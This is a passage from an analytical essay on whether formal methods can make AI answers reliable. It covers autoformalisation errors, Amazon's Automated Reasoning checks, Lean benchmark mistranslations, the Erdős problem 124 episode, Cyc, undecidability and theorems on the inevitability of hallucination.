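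*SALUS* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for BIRD, a benchmark that pairs questions in English with database queries. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 of its 1,534 development tasks by hand and found errors in 68. BIRD's team had released an update in November 2025 after a manual review meant to remove errors, but it left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged. A benchmark isn't a knowledge base, but these errors remained even though BIRD is small and has an active team.

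Premise 3 is therefore most plausible where the record itself makes the statement true. A student is enrolled because the university has registered her, and a passenger has a seat because the airline has confirmed the booking. The closed-world assumption is also reasonable here, and record keepers have a strong reason to correct errors. For facts about the wider world, the record can only be updated after events happen, and a formal system can be no more accurate than the people or models that update it.

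## Translating ordinary language into formal statements

A system whose knowledge base has no false entries can still give a wrong answer if the question is translated incorrectly into formal language. Premise 4 rules this out by assuming that questions and answers pass faithfully between ordinary and formal language. A checker reads only formal statements, so someone has to translate, or "formalise", what people write. The checker can prove that one formal statement follows from others, but it cannot check whether those statements match what the user meant, so it can give a valid proof of the answer to a different question.

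Language models now do much of this translating, which researchers call autoformalisation. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) points out that even defining success is hard. The formal statement should mean the same thing as the original, but ordinary language is ambiguous, and formal languages usually can't express everything it can.

### One sentence, two rules

Suppose a staff handbook contains the sentence "Employees may not take parental leave unless they have worked here for more than 12 months." Let T stand for "has worked here for more than 12 months" and E for "is eligible for parental leave". The sentence has two defensible formalisations:

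- One-way: if not T, then not E.
- Two-way: if not T, then not E; and if T, then E.

A logician would probably choose the first, because the sentence only mentions what rules people out. Many employees would read it as a promise of leave to everyone who has passed 12 months, which is the second.

Priya has worked there for 18 months. Under the two-way rule, the engine proves that she is eligible. Under the one-way rule, it can't determine whether she is, because she has met one condition and there may be others. Suppose the employer also requires full-time hours, a condition set out in a different document, and Priya works part-time. The engine's proof under the two-way rule is then valid, but its conclusion is false. If the employer instead meant to promise leave to everyone after 12 months, the one-way rule is wrong, and the engine can't answer a question that the handbook does answer.

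Both rules are well formed and consistent, so no logical test can determine which one the employer meant. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a system for verifying translations into logic, and assumes that a sentence can have several admissible readings. The system certifies a translation if it is provably equivalent to at least one of them. If it derived both readings of the handbook, it would certify either rule, so a certificate would show that the translation is defensible but not that it is what the employer meant.

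### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the product works.

The customer uploads a policy document. A language model goes through it passage by passage, defines variables and writes rules that relate them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example with the variables isFullTime, tenureMonths and eligibleForParentalLeave. The rule is that a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. The customer can then inspect the rules, test them on sample questions and correct them, but this is optional.

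Second, when the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises and claims. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave and the chatbot says she is eligible. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver compares the translations by what they mean, not how they are written. With the default setting and three models, all three must agree.

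Third, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, compares the claim with the rules. In this example, no case satisfies the rule and the premises but makes the claim false, so the verdict is "Valid". There are seven possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim | The chatbot tells a full-time employee with 18 months' service that she is eligible |
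| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false | The chatbot tells the same employee that she isn't eligible |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | The employee mentions her 18 months but not her hours, and the chatbot says she is eligible |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | The employee says she is both full-time and part-time |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Someone asks whether "they" can take leave without saying who |
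| No translations | The text doesn't match the policy's variables | Someone asks about the weather |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the size limit | An answer contains hundreds of connected claims |

The system tests for "Impossible" before "Valid". Contradictory rules imply every claim, a problem known as explosion, but they also contradict every premise. With this order, a policy that contradicts itself produces "Impossible" verdicts instead of making every claim "Valid".

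The leave rule is also one-way, though in the opposite direction from the rule in the handbook example. It determines who is eligible but not who isn't. If the chatbot correctly tells a part-time employee that she can't take leave, the verdict is only "Satisfiable", because the rule doesn't exclude her.

AWS warns that a "Valid" verdict covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. In its example, a student claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the system may judge the claim valid. It would probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so the operator has to read that list as well as the verdict.

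An and colleagues give a more complicated example that shows why a solver is useful. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar, in batches of five, and use them for up to half the fee, but the discount is then capped at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in during the low season, and the chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough.

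Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved this reply because the visit costs $35.75 without credits. The solver found a cheaper way using credits. The fee is then $38.125, but she buys $15 of credit for $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. The verdict was "Satisfiable" because the answer depends on whether she uses credits.

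But this result depends on reading "final expense" as what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the fee itself, the fee would rise to about $41.94. After using $15 of credit, she would pay $26.94 in cash and $9 for the credits, or $35.94 in total. This assumes that the limit on credits still depends on the fee before tax, as in the formal rules. She couldn't afford the visit with or without the credits, so the chatbot would have been right. The solver's arithmetic is correct under both readings, and the policy's wording doesn't clearly favour either.

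### What "up to 99%" measures

When Amazon released the product in August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". An AWS blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeated the figure, but neither gave the data behind it. The closest published evidence is in the technical paper. The first version, released by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues in November 2025, claimed more than 99% "soundness", and the later version by An and colleagues gives detailed results. Neither version presents its results as the source of the launch figure.

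"Soundness" has an unusual meaning here. In logic, it is a property that an inference method either has or lacks. An and colleagues define it as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They tested it on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with answers written by people. They made incorrect answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions, which gave 563 pairs of questions and answers, 377 of them correct. The system judged each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions:

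| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| All other answers | 10 | 548 |

The system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, leaving 962 of 1,131 unvalidated. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

A program that never approved an answer would have a soundness of 100%, just as a model that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0% on AA-Omniscience. A program that approved every answer would score 67% on this test, because two thirds of the answers were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, and also report the share of correct answers that were approved.

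Users who see an accepted answer need to know how often accepted answers are wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which compares ways of checking mathematical translations, uses this measure, called the accepted-error rate. Amazon's system had a rate of 5.6%, with 10 of its 179 accepted items wrong.

This rate also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly and the rates from the test still apply. Out of 1,000 answers, the system would approve about 134 correct ones and two wrong ones. About 98.7% of approved answers would be right, compared with 90% before the check, but the system would fail to approve more than 760 correct answers.

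The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge with extended reasoning, did surprisingly well on the same data. It approved 622 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, so 92.7% of its approvals were right, compared with 94.4% for Amazon's system. It approved more than three times as many correct answers as Amazon's system, but also nearly five times as many incorrect ones. The formal system is therefore the better choice only if a wrong approval does much more harm than a missed correct answer.

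An and colleagues argue that this is the case in regulated industries, where a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person. They tested revision on policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the formal versions. After three rounds of revision based on the system's feedback, the share of answers it approved rose from 9% to 46%. This doesn't show that the newly approved answers were right, since the same system gave the feedback and approved the answers.

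Another of their tests was somewhat reassuring. Amazon's system ended up approving a revised answer to only one of 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source. The four alternative methods approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them.

The 1,689 decisions on ConditionalQA, by contrast, relied on policy models that nobody had corrected by hand. In a small case study, the researchers measured the effect of vetting a formalisation of the airline Ryanair's refund policy. Correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. Vetting took several person-hours. The researchers kept only about a third of the tests aside during vetting, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

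Vetting uncovered an error in how the language model had handled exceptions. The policy first denies refunds to people who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later grants refunds to people the airline refused to board. The model had turned both statements into rules without exceptions. When a passenger denied boarding asked about a refund, the system returned "Impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules, so the engineers could find the error.

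Another problem was an ambiguity in the policy itself, which needed a human decision because more careful translation could not resolve it. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it's unclear whether this includes passengers who travelled anyway.

Almost everyone who wrote the paper works for Amazon, and their version of the data set isn't public. They also caution that their artificial errors may differ from the ones chatbots make in practice.

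### Statements that compile but mean something else

Researchers can measure translation errors better in mathematics, because they have published many pairs of informal and formal statements. A formal statement "compiles" if the proof assistant accepts it as well formed, but it may still mean something different from the informal original.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difference with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points.) A direct translation into Lean compiles but is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. Mathematicians take for granted that the set isn't empty, but the formal statement must include this assumption. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, a leading autoformaliser changed the meaning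 in 19% of its translations.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of human and automated judges. It uses miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, each with an informal and a formal statement. The automated judge used back-translation, in which models translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original. Each translator had up to 128 attempts at formalising each problem. On the test half of the benchmark, the automated judge accepted translations by a system called Herald for 97.5% of the problems, while human evaluators accepted only 62.7%. For the Kimina autoformaliser, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

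When Kimina had only one attempt per problem, automated checking accepted 58.6% of the problems, while people accepted 88.1%, so the judge wasn't simply too lenient. An unreliable judge probably rejects many good translations but, given 128 attempts, almost always accepts at least one. A high score after many attempts is therefore weak evidence that the accepted translation is right.

Back-translation can also miss errors. Translated back into English, the false Lean statement about compact sets would naturally read "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". This matches the original word for word, because the original also omits the condition missing from the Lean statement.

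Ospanov and colleagues also measured how translation errors affect a complete system. Earlier work had reported an accuracy of about 97% for Herald's translations and 70.8% for Kimina Prover, which writes the proofs. If both figures held and the errors were independent, together they would solve about 69% of the problems. But when people checked the proved statements against the original problems, the combined accuracy was 34.8%.

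Mistranslation and flaws in the benchmark were both causes. In more than half of the benchmark's problems, the formal statement differed from the informal one. Many of the formal statements were easier, which made the provers look better than they were. A stronger pair of programs solved 49.2% of the original test problems and 69.7% after the researchers corrected the benchmark.

These percentages also depend on how strictly the judges define "means the same". *Fyan* (2026) rechecked a benchmark of 300 formal statements, half of them labeled "consistent" with their source. The new criterion allowed only differences that a reader could immediately tell don't affect the meaning. Of the 150 consistent statements, 56 were relabeled inconsistent, and none changed in the other direction. This lowered the share of statements judged faithful from 50% to about 31%.

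Context is a further difficulty. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can judge a statement in isolation, because its meaning depends on surrounding definitions and unstated conventions. Their benchmark supplies this context and matches informal and formal statements phrase by phrase.

### Catching the mismatches

Amazon uses several independent translations of the same text. Requiring all three models to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. This requirement filters out mistakes that only one model makes, but not a misreading that all three share. Models trained on similar text may well misread a word such as "unless" in the same way.

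Trying to prove or disprove a formal statement catches different errors. *FaithformBench* (2026) sorts mistranslations into three types, based on whether the original statement is valid and whether its translation is true. In "error induction", a valid statement becomes a false one, as in the compact set example. A prover can expose this error by finding a counterexample, such as the empty set.

In "silent correction", the translator turns an invalid statement into a true one. For example, someone claims that 2x is greater than x for every number x, which is false for zero and negative numbers. If the translator adds the condition that x is positive, the checker accepts the claim. This is particularly serious for a system meant to catch a chatbot's errors, because the translator repairs the error before the checker runs. The third type, "semantic drift", covers any other change of meaning.

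Proof attempts can find errors that language models miss. *M2F* (2026) describes a statement in the FATE-H benchmark that was inconsistent and therefore impossible to prove. The researchers asked several leading models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, to check its meaning, but none flagged a problem. Experts found the error only when they examined where a system got stuck trying to prove the statement.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of the same name, whose maintainers combine these methods. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. More than a third of the 7,559 statements are tests or basic facts meant to check that definitions behave as expected. The maintainers also regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the collection. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find mistranslations rather than discoveries.

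They have fixed 291 mistranslations. The outside count of 511 corrections mentioned earlier evidently uses a broader definition. In at least 83% of the 291, the original wording was accurate and explicit, and the translation introduced the error. Ambiguous English was therefore not the main problem, at least in a field whose authors try to write precisely.

Formalising a statement can also improve the original. Mathematicians made several attempts to formalise problem 978 in a list of questions by Paul Erdős, then realised that the published wording left out necessary conditions. They rewrote it.

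### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle produced a Lean proof of another problem from the list, number 124. The proof was correct, but it answered the easier of two questions Erdős had asked.

The problem concerns several number bases d, each at least 2, whose values of 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every whole number is a sum of one number per base, where each number uses only the digits 0 and 1 when written in its base. With these bases, for example, 6 is 1 + 5 + 0, since 5 is "11" in base 4.

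cameronfreer, in *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, a later formalisation, explains that the solved version allows a 1 in the units place of each base, while the open conjecture doesn't. This small difference matters a great deal. Without the units, bases 3, 4 and 7 provide only 3, 9, 12 and so on, 4, 16, 20 and so on, and 7, 49, 56 and so on. No combination of these gives 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the harder question can only be about sufficiently large numbers.

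Mathematicians discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread started by Nguyễn (2025). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof answered a question Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. But the original 1996 paper contained a harder version, which the proof did not appear to address. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder problem and miswrote it. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

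The formal statement also contained an error. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it initially included an unintended extra hypothesis that could have made the problem easier. Aristotle's proof did not use it.

The proof was valid, and the formal statement was close enough to Erdős's 1997 wording for the result to count. But that wording didn't match the question mathematicians cared about. Neither Lean nor a perfect translator working from the 1997 text could have detected the mismatch. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes more generally that proving a weakened formalisation doesn't by itself settle the intended conjecture.

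### Programs that meet their specification

Software verification has the same problem. Engineers prove that a program always satisfies its specification, so the proof covers only what the specification includes.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. If the engineers add that the output must be as long as the input, a program that turns 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0 still passes. They must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the specification sets no limit on how long the program may take.

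Language models can help write formal specifications from comments or documentation, but ordinary language is ambiguous, so there is no single correct translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) presents a tool that turns English descriptions of what a program should do into formal conditions that a computer can test. Its designers aim for a faithful translation rather than the only authoritative one. They evaluate the tool on examples that already have formal conditions. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but it can't reveal requirements missing from both the English descriptions and the formal conditions.

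### Whether a short specification is easier to review

Defenders of formal methods reasonably reply that a person only has to check the statement of what an answer or proof is supposed to establish, which is much shorter than the answer or proof itself. The discussion of problem 124 supports this. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement, and Bloom gave his verdict on the same morning's result within about two and a half hours. Because Lean had already checked the proof, the discussion could focus on what it established.

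Formalization saves a reviewer the most work when the statement is short, uses familiar definitions and has a long proof. It saves less when the reviewer must also check the definitions the statement relies on. It saves nothing for a simple factual answer, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, because the formal version is about as long as the answer.

Company policies can be long. An and colleagues ran a 274-page document through Amazon's system and obtained 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. They note that inspecting every rule carefully gives strong assurance but is difficult when many complex rules interact. The effort is easier to justify if the company uses the same rules for thousands of questions.

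Even a short formal document can be hard to read. Cloud access policies determine who may access what in a system, and administrators often struggle to verify that a policy permits exactly what they intend, whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that produces a readable summary of the requests a policy permits and checks the summary mathematically against the policy. In a user study of people reviewing policy changes, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest sub-task from 39% to 93%. This suggests that people can review formal rules well, but may need a readable summary alongside them.

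The reply is weakest for chatbots, which require two translations. A company can review the translation of its policy once and reuse it, but the system has to translate every new question and answer as it arrives, and nobody reviews those translations before it gives a verdict. If the models turn "I've been here since last spring" into 18 months instead of six, the system will produce a proof that an ineligible employee is eligible for leave, even if the policy's translation was perfectly vetted.

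## How much can be put into formal rules

Even if every entry in a company's knowledge base is correct and every question is translated faithfully, the system can't answer a question that depends on rules nobody has written. Premise 5, that formal terms can express enough of what people ask, could fail because the rules take too much work to write or because no computer could reason with them in a reasonable time.

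### Expert systems and Cyc

The best-known rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which applied if-then rules that engineers wrote with specialists. MYCIN, from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics. XCON helped Digital Equipment Corporation choose compatible parts for the computers its customers ordered. Each performed well in its own field but had no rules for anything else.

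Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give machines common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, present it as a remedy for unreliable language models. Cyc's staff looked for knowledge that writers take for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" becomes "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The staff therefore had to enter that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. They then made each rule as general as they could, in this case "animals have heads".

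By 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of hand-written assertions, which had taken 2,000 person-years of work. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 4 million hours, or at most 12 minutes per assertion if there were at least 20 million. The company couldn't speed up the work by hiring more people, because larger teams were harder to coordinate and generally produced less in total.

A good general rule can save much of this work. It would take about 50 million separate entries to record that a moose is not a mouse and do the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead linked the system to the standard biological classification and added a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

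Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds, with a source for every step. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and included an intermediate prediction of slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could look for in patients' records. Lenat and Marcus don't report how often Cyc's answers are right. They also concede that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that its English is much worse than a chatbot's, and that it is often too slow. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), Cyc's reception outside its own company has been lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

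Cyc's breadth also made its conclusions somewhat less certain, because almost all of its rules are true only by default. In one example, it concludes that a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, using rules such as "people love their children". The inference is valid, but the rule has exceptions, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. If an argument used a hundred rules, each independently right 99% of the time, all of them would hold in only about 37% of cases.

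Cyc reduces this risk by collecting arguments for and against each answer and preferring the more specific arguments. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria does too. This guess is sensible but could be false. A system that covers everyday life with rules like these does not satisfy premise 3, which requires the rules to be true.

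### Why expressive logics are slow

Cyc needed an unusually expressive logic. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. A logic needs the quantifiers "every" and "some" to express this difference. Basic Datalog can't express that every Swede has a mother unless someone has entered each mother by name. A sentence such as "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to invade" is even harder to express, because it contains statements about other statements.

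The more a logic can express, the harder it tends to be to work out what follows from a set of statements in it. Computer scientists have known this since at least the 1980s, when Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque described the trade-off. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) report how hard this reasoning is for three of the logics below.

| Logic | What it adds | Finding out whether a statement follows |
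|---|---|---|
| Datalog | If-then rules about named things | Always finishes, and is fast for a fixed set of rules |
| Propositional logic | "And", "or" and "not", but no "every" or "some" | Always finishes, but every known method is very slow on some problems |
| Presburger arithmetic | "Every" and "some" for whole numbers, with addition and order | Always finishes, but the time on the hardest problems grows doubly exponentially |
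| First-order logic | "Every" and "some" for any things and relations | No program finishes with the right answer every time |

The simplest method for propositional logic is to try every combination of true and false. With 50 basic statements there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, which a computer testing a billion per second would finish in 13 days. With 80 statements, it would need 38 million years. Modern solvers skip most combinations and can often handle thousands of statements, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every problem.

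Cyc's language is more expressive than any of these. To make it usable, the team added more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one type of problem. One of them stores every chain of locations in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without tracing the steps between them. A general theorem prover remained as a last resort, but Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. So the team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

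Cyc can therefore express many questions that it can't answer. For the argument to lead to a useful system, premise 5 must mean that the system can answer a question, which is a stronger condition than being able to express it in formal terms.

### Undecidability and "I don't know"

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer to every instance of it in a finite time. One such problem is deciding whether a statement follows from others in first-order logic. A program that tries all possible proofs, shortest first, will eventually find one if the statement follows. If it doesn't follow, the search may never end, and while the program is still running, the user can't tell whether a proof exists.

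Undecidability rules out only a system that must always answer. A prover that stops after ten seconds and outputs "I don't know" if it has found nothing will never state a falsehood because of undecidability. Some questions will remain unanswered, however good the prover and however long the time limit, but they may be rare, and people may never ask them.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which involves determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. An abstaining system can run the program for a million steps. If the program stops, the system outputs "yes". If the program returns to exactly the same state as before, it will repeat forever, so the system outputs "no". Otherwise, the system outputs "I don't know", so every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct.

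A designer can easily lose this protection by having the system treat a search that ran out of time as a "no". This extends the closed-world assumption to cases where a proof exists but the search hasn't reached it. The resulting errors come from that design decision, not from undecidability. Many practical rule systems never face the problem, because engineers write rules about refunds or employee leave in restricted logics where every search finishes.

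### A proof that hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues make the much stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. They imagine a world in which every question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). They treat a language model h as a program that gives an answer h(s) to every question, and count any difference between h(s) and f(s) as a hallucination.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models and the questions, then construct f so that its answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model with the same number:

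f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i.

With three models and three questions, the construction might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Along the diagonal from the top left, the models' answers are yes, yes, no. The correct answer is the opposite in each case, so Model 1 is wrong about Question 1, Model 2 about Question 2, and Model 3 about Question 3. The same method works for an infinite list, which can include every model at every stage of its training.

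Xu and colleagues show that each model errs infinitely often by choosing f(sᵢ) to differ from the answers of every model up to and including number i. This requires more possible answers than yes and no. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about Question 5 and every later question.

The list can contain any family of models that a computer program could list. According to Xu and colleagues, one such family includes every existing language model. But no program can list all the models that always answer. If one could, the truth function f would be computable and would appear on the list, which is impossible because f is built to differ from every model on it. For this wider class, Xu and colleagues take the models one at a time and show that each gets some truth function wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove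 that there is a single truth function that every such model gets wrong, although no program can compute that function.

The proof doesn't depend on neural networks, probability or training text. A rule engine that answers every question is a program that turns questions into answers, so it has a row in the table, and the truth function differs from that row on at least one question. The proof also covers a language model with an external aid such as retrieval, if the aid is fixed in advance and the system must always answer, because the combination is still a program. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless takes the theorem to reinforce the need for such aids.

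Xu and colleagues give a better reason for exempting systems with external knowledge, which is that a database or a set of rules can supply information about f beyond the training examples. The benefit comes from somebody already knowing the relevant part of the truth, which is premise 3. They leave open whether the approach can scale to real tasks.

The truth in this proof, a function f, is also chosen to make the models fail. For a calculator to fail, f must give a different answer to one of its sums, and such a function isn't arithmetic. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular program is wrong about our world.

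The halting problem supports a more convincing version of this argument. Whether a given program halts is a real fact, not one constructed to make a model fail. Any program that always answers this question must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a finite list of corrections would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Some hallucination is therefore inevitable for any system, formal or generative, that must answer every such question.

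Abstention avoids both versions. By Xu and colleagues' strict definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever it differs from f(s), but they accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true but weak, because that world need not be ours. A calculator's answer to 3 + 8, for example, is wrong only in a world where 3 + 8 isn't 11. A system that answers only when it has a correct derivation from true premises makes no errors in the actual world.

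### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki and colleagues object that users care how often a model is wrong, not whether it is wrong about infinitely many possible questions. Suppose people ask Question 1 half the time, Question 2 a quarter of the time, Question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from Question 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user will get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

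They prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of error can be made as low as one likes, whatever the truth function is. Their proof uses a program called RoteMemorizer, which stores the answers it has seen and abstains on any other question by returning an empty string. The most general defence of learning from data against Xu's theorem therefore relies on a lookup table, which is a very simple formal system.

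The drawback of RoteMemorizer is that it must be trained on nearly all the inputs it will receive. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no other method could do much better in the worst case. They recommend assumptions that reflect how natural language works. A formal rule is a very strong assumption of this kind. The rules of addition give the answers to infinitely many sums that nobody has stored, but no such rule exists for arbitrary facts like birthdays.

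### Staying valid by saying less

Other theorems concern systems that produce new statements instead of answering fixed questions. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine an opponent who picks a "language" (here, any infinite set of valid statements) from a list of candidates and reveals the language's members one at a time. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid statements that it hasn't already seen. It never receives feedback on its output.

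A simplified version of one of their examples uses numbers in place of statements. The candidate languages are "all integers" and, for every integer a, "all integers from a upwards". Suppose the examples so far are 4, −2 and 7. A cautious generator produces only numbers from −2 upwards. It can't be wrong, because every candidate that contains the examples also contains those numbers. But if the language is all integers, the generator always leaves out infinitely many valid numbers below the lowest example.

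A less restricted generator could produce any integer. It would cover every valid number, but if the language is "all integers from −2 upwards", it could also produce invalid ones such as −50. No later example will show that this is an error, because the opponent reveals only valid numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can eventually avoid all errors for any countable list of candidate languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises their method. The generator keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and draws from the last one it has reached. The true language eventually joins the chain, and every later candidate is contained in it, so the output is valid. However, the output may come from an ever narrower part of the language.

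Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, define breadth as the ability to produce every valid statement not yet seen. They prove that, for most interesting lists of candidates, no generator that writes one token at a time can achieve breadth without also producing invalid statements. The result covers language models, including those that can run code, and would also cover a rule system that had to learn its rules from valid examples alone. Other researchers have since extended it to more kinds of generator.

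Allowing the generator to leave out a finite number of valid statements doesn't help, at least if its range of outputs eventually stops changing. But with enough examples labelled valid or invalid, it can achieve validity and breadth for any countable list. For instance, if the opponent also reveals that −50 isn't in the language, the generator can rule out "all integers".

The rule "no number below −2 is valid" excludes infinitely many errors at once, which no collection of valid examples can do. This is a good argument for writing rules, but the advantage depends on someone knowing the rule. Kalavasis and colleagues draw a different practical lesson, that human feedback after pretraining can supply the missing negative examples, so their theorem doesn't favour hand-written rules over every kind of training.

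*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers generators that may keep making errors at a fixed rate. For every such rate, there is a list of candidates that a generator can handle at that rate but no lower. The paper leaves open when accepting more errors allows greater breadth, and nobody has yet derived a general formula for this tradeoff.

### Floridi's conjecture

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed such an exchange rate. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suggests that the more varied a system's inputs and outputs are, the less certain anyone can be that it is always right. He defines two quantities for a system M:

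certainty: C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)]

scope: S(M) = K(I) + K(O).

Here f(x) is the system's output for the input x, and Spec(x) is the correct output. The supremum, "sup", is the highest error probability for any single input. I and O are the sets of possible inputs and outputs, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. The conjecture is that for every "sufficiently expressive" system,

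C(M) · S(M) ≤ k,

where k is a universal constant between 0 and 1.

Floridi's own example of an infallible system, a pocket calculator, violates the bound k on C · S. The calculator never errs within its range, so C = 1 and its scope S would have to be less than one bit. But program lengths come in whole bits, and describing the calculator's inputs and outputs takes at least one, so C · S is at least 1 and exceeds k.

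He could reply that a calculator isn't "sufficiently expressive", since he says the conjecture doesn't concern trivial devices. But he also cites certified operating-system components and SAT solvers (programs that test whether a propositional formula can be true) as examples of high certainty and low scope. If these are sufficiently expressive, they violate the inequality for the same reason the calculator does. If they aren't, the conjecture doesn't apply to the symbolic systems it is meant to describe.

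A larger k wouldn't fix the formula. A correct lookup table that matches random product codes to random prices makes no errors, so C = 1 however long the table is. But random entries can't be compressed, so S grows with each one, and a long enough table exceeds any value of k.

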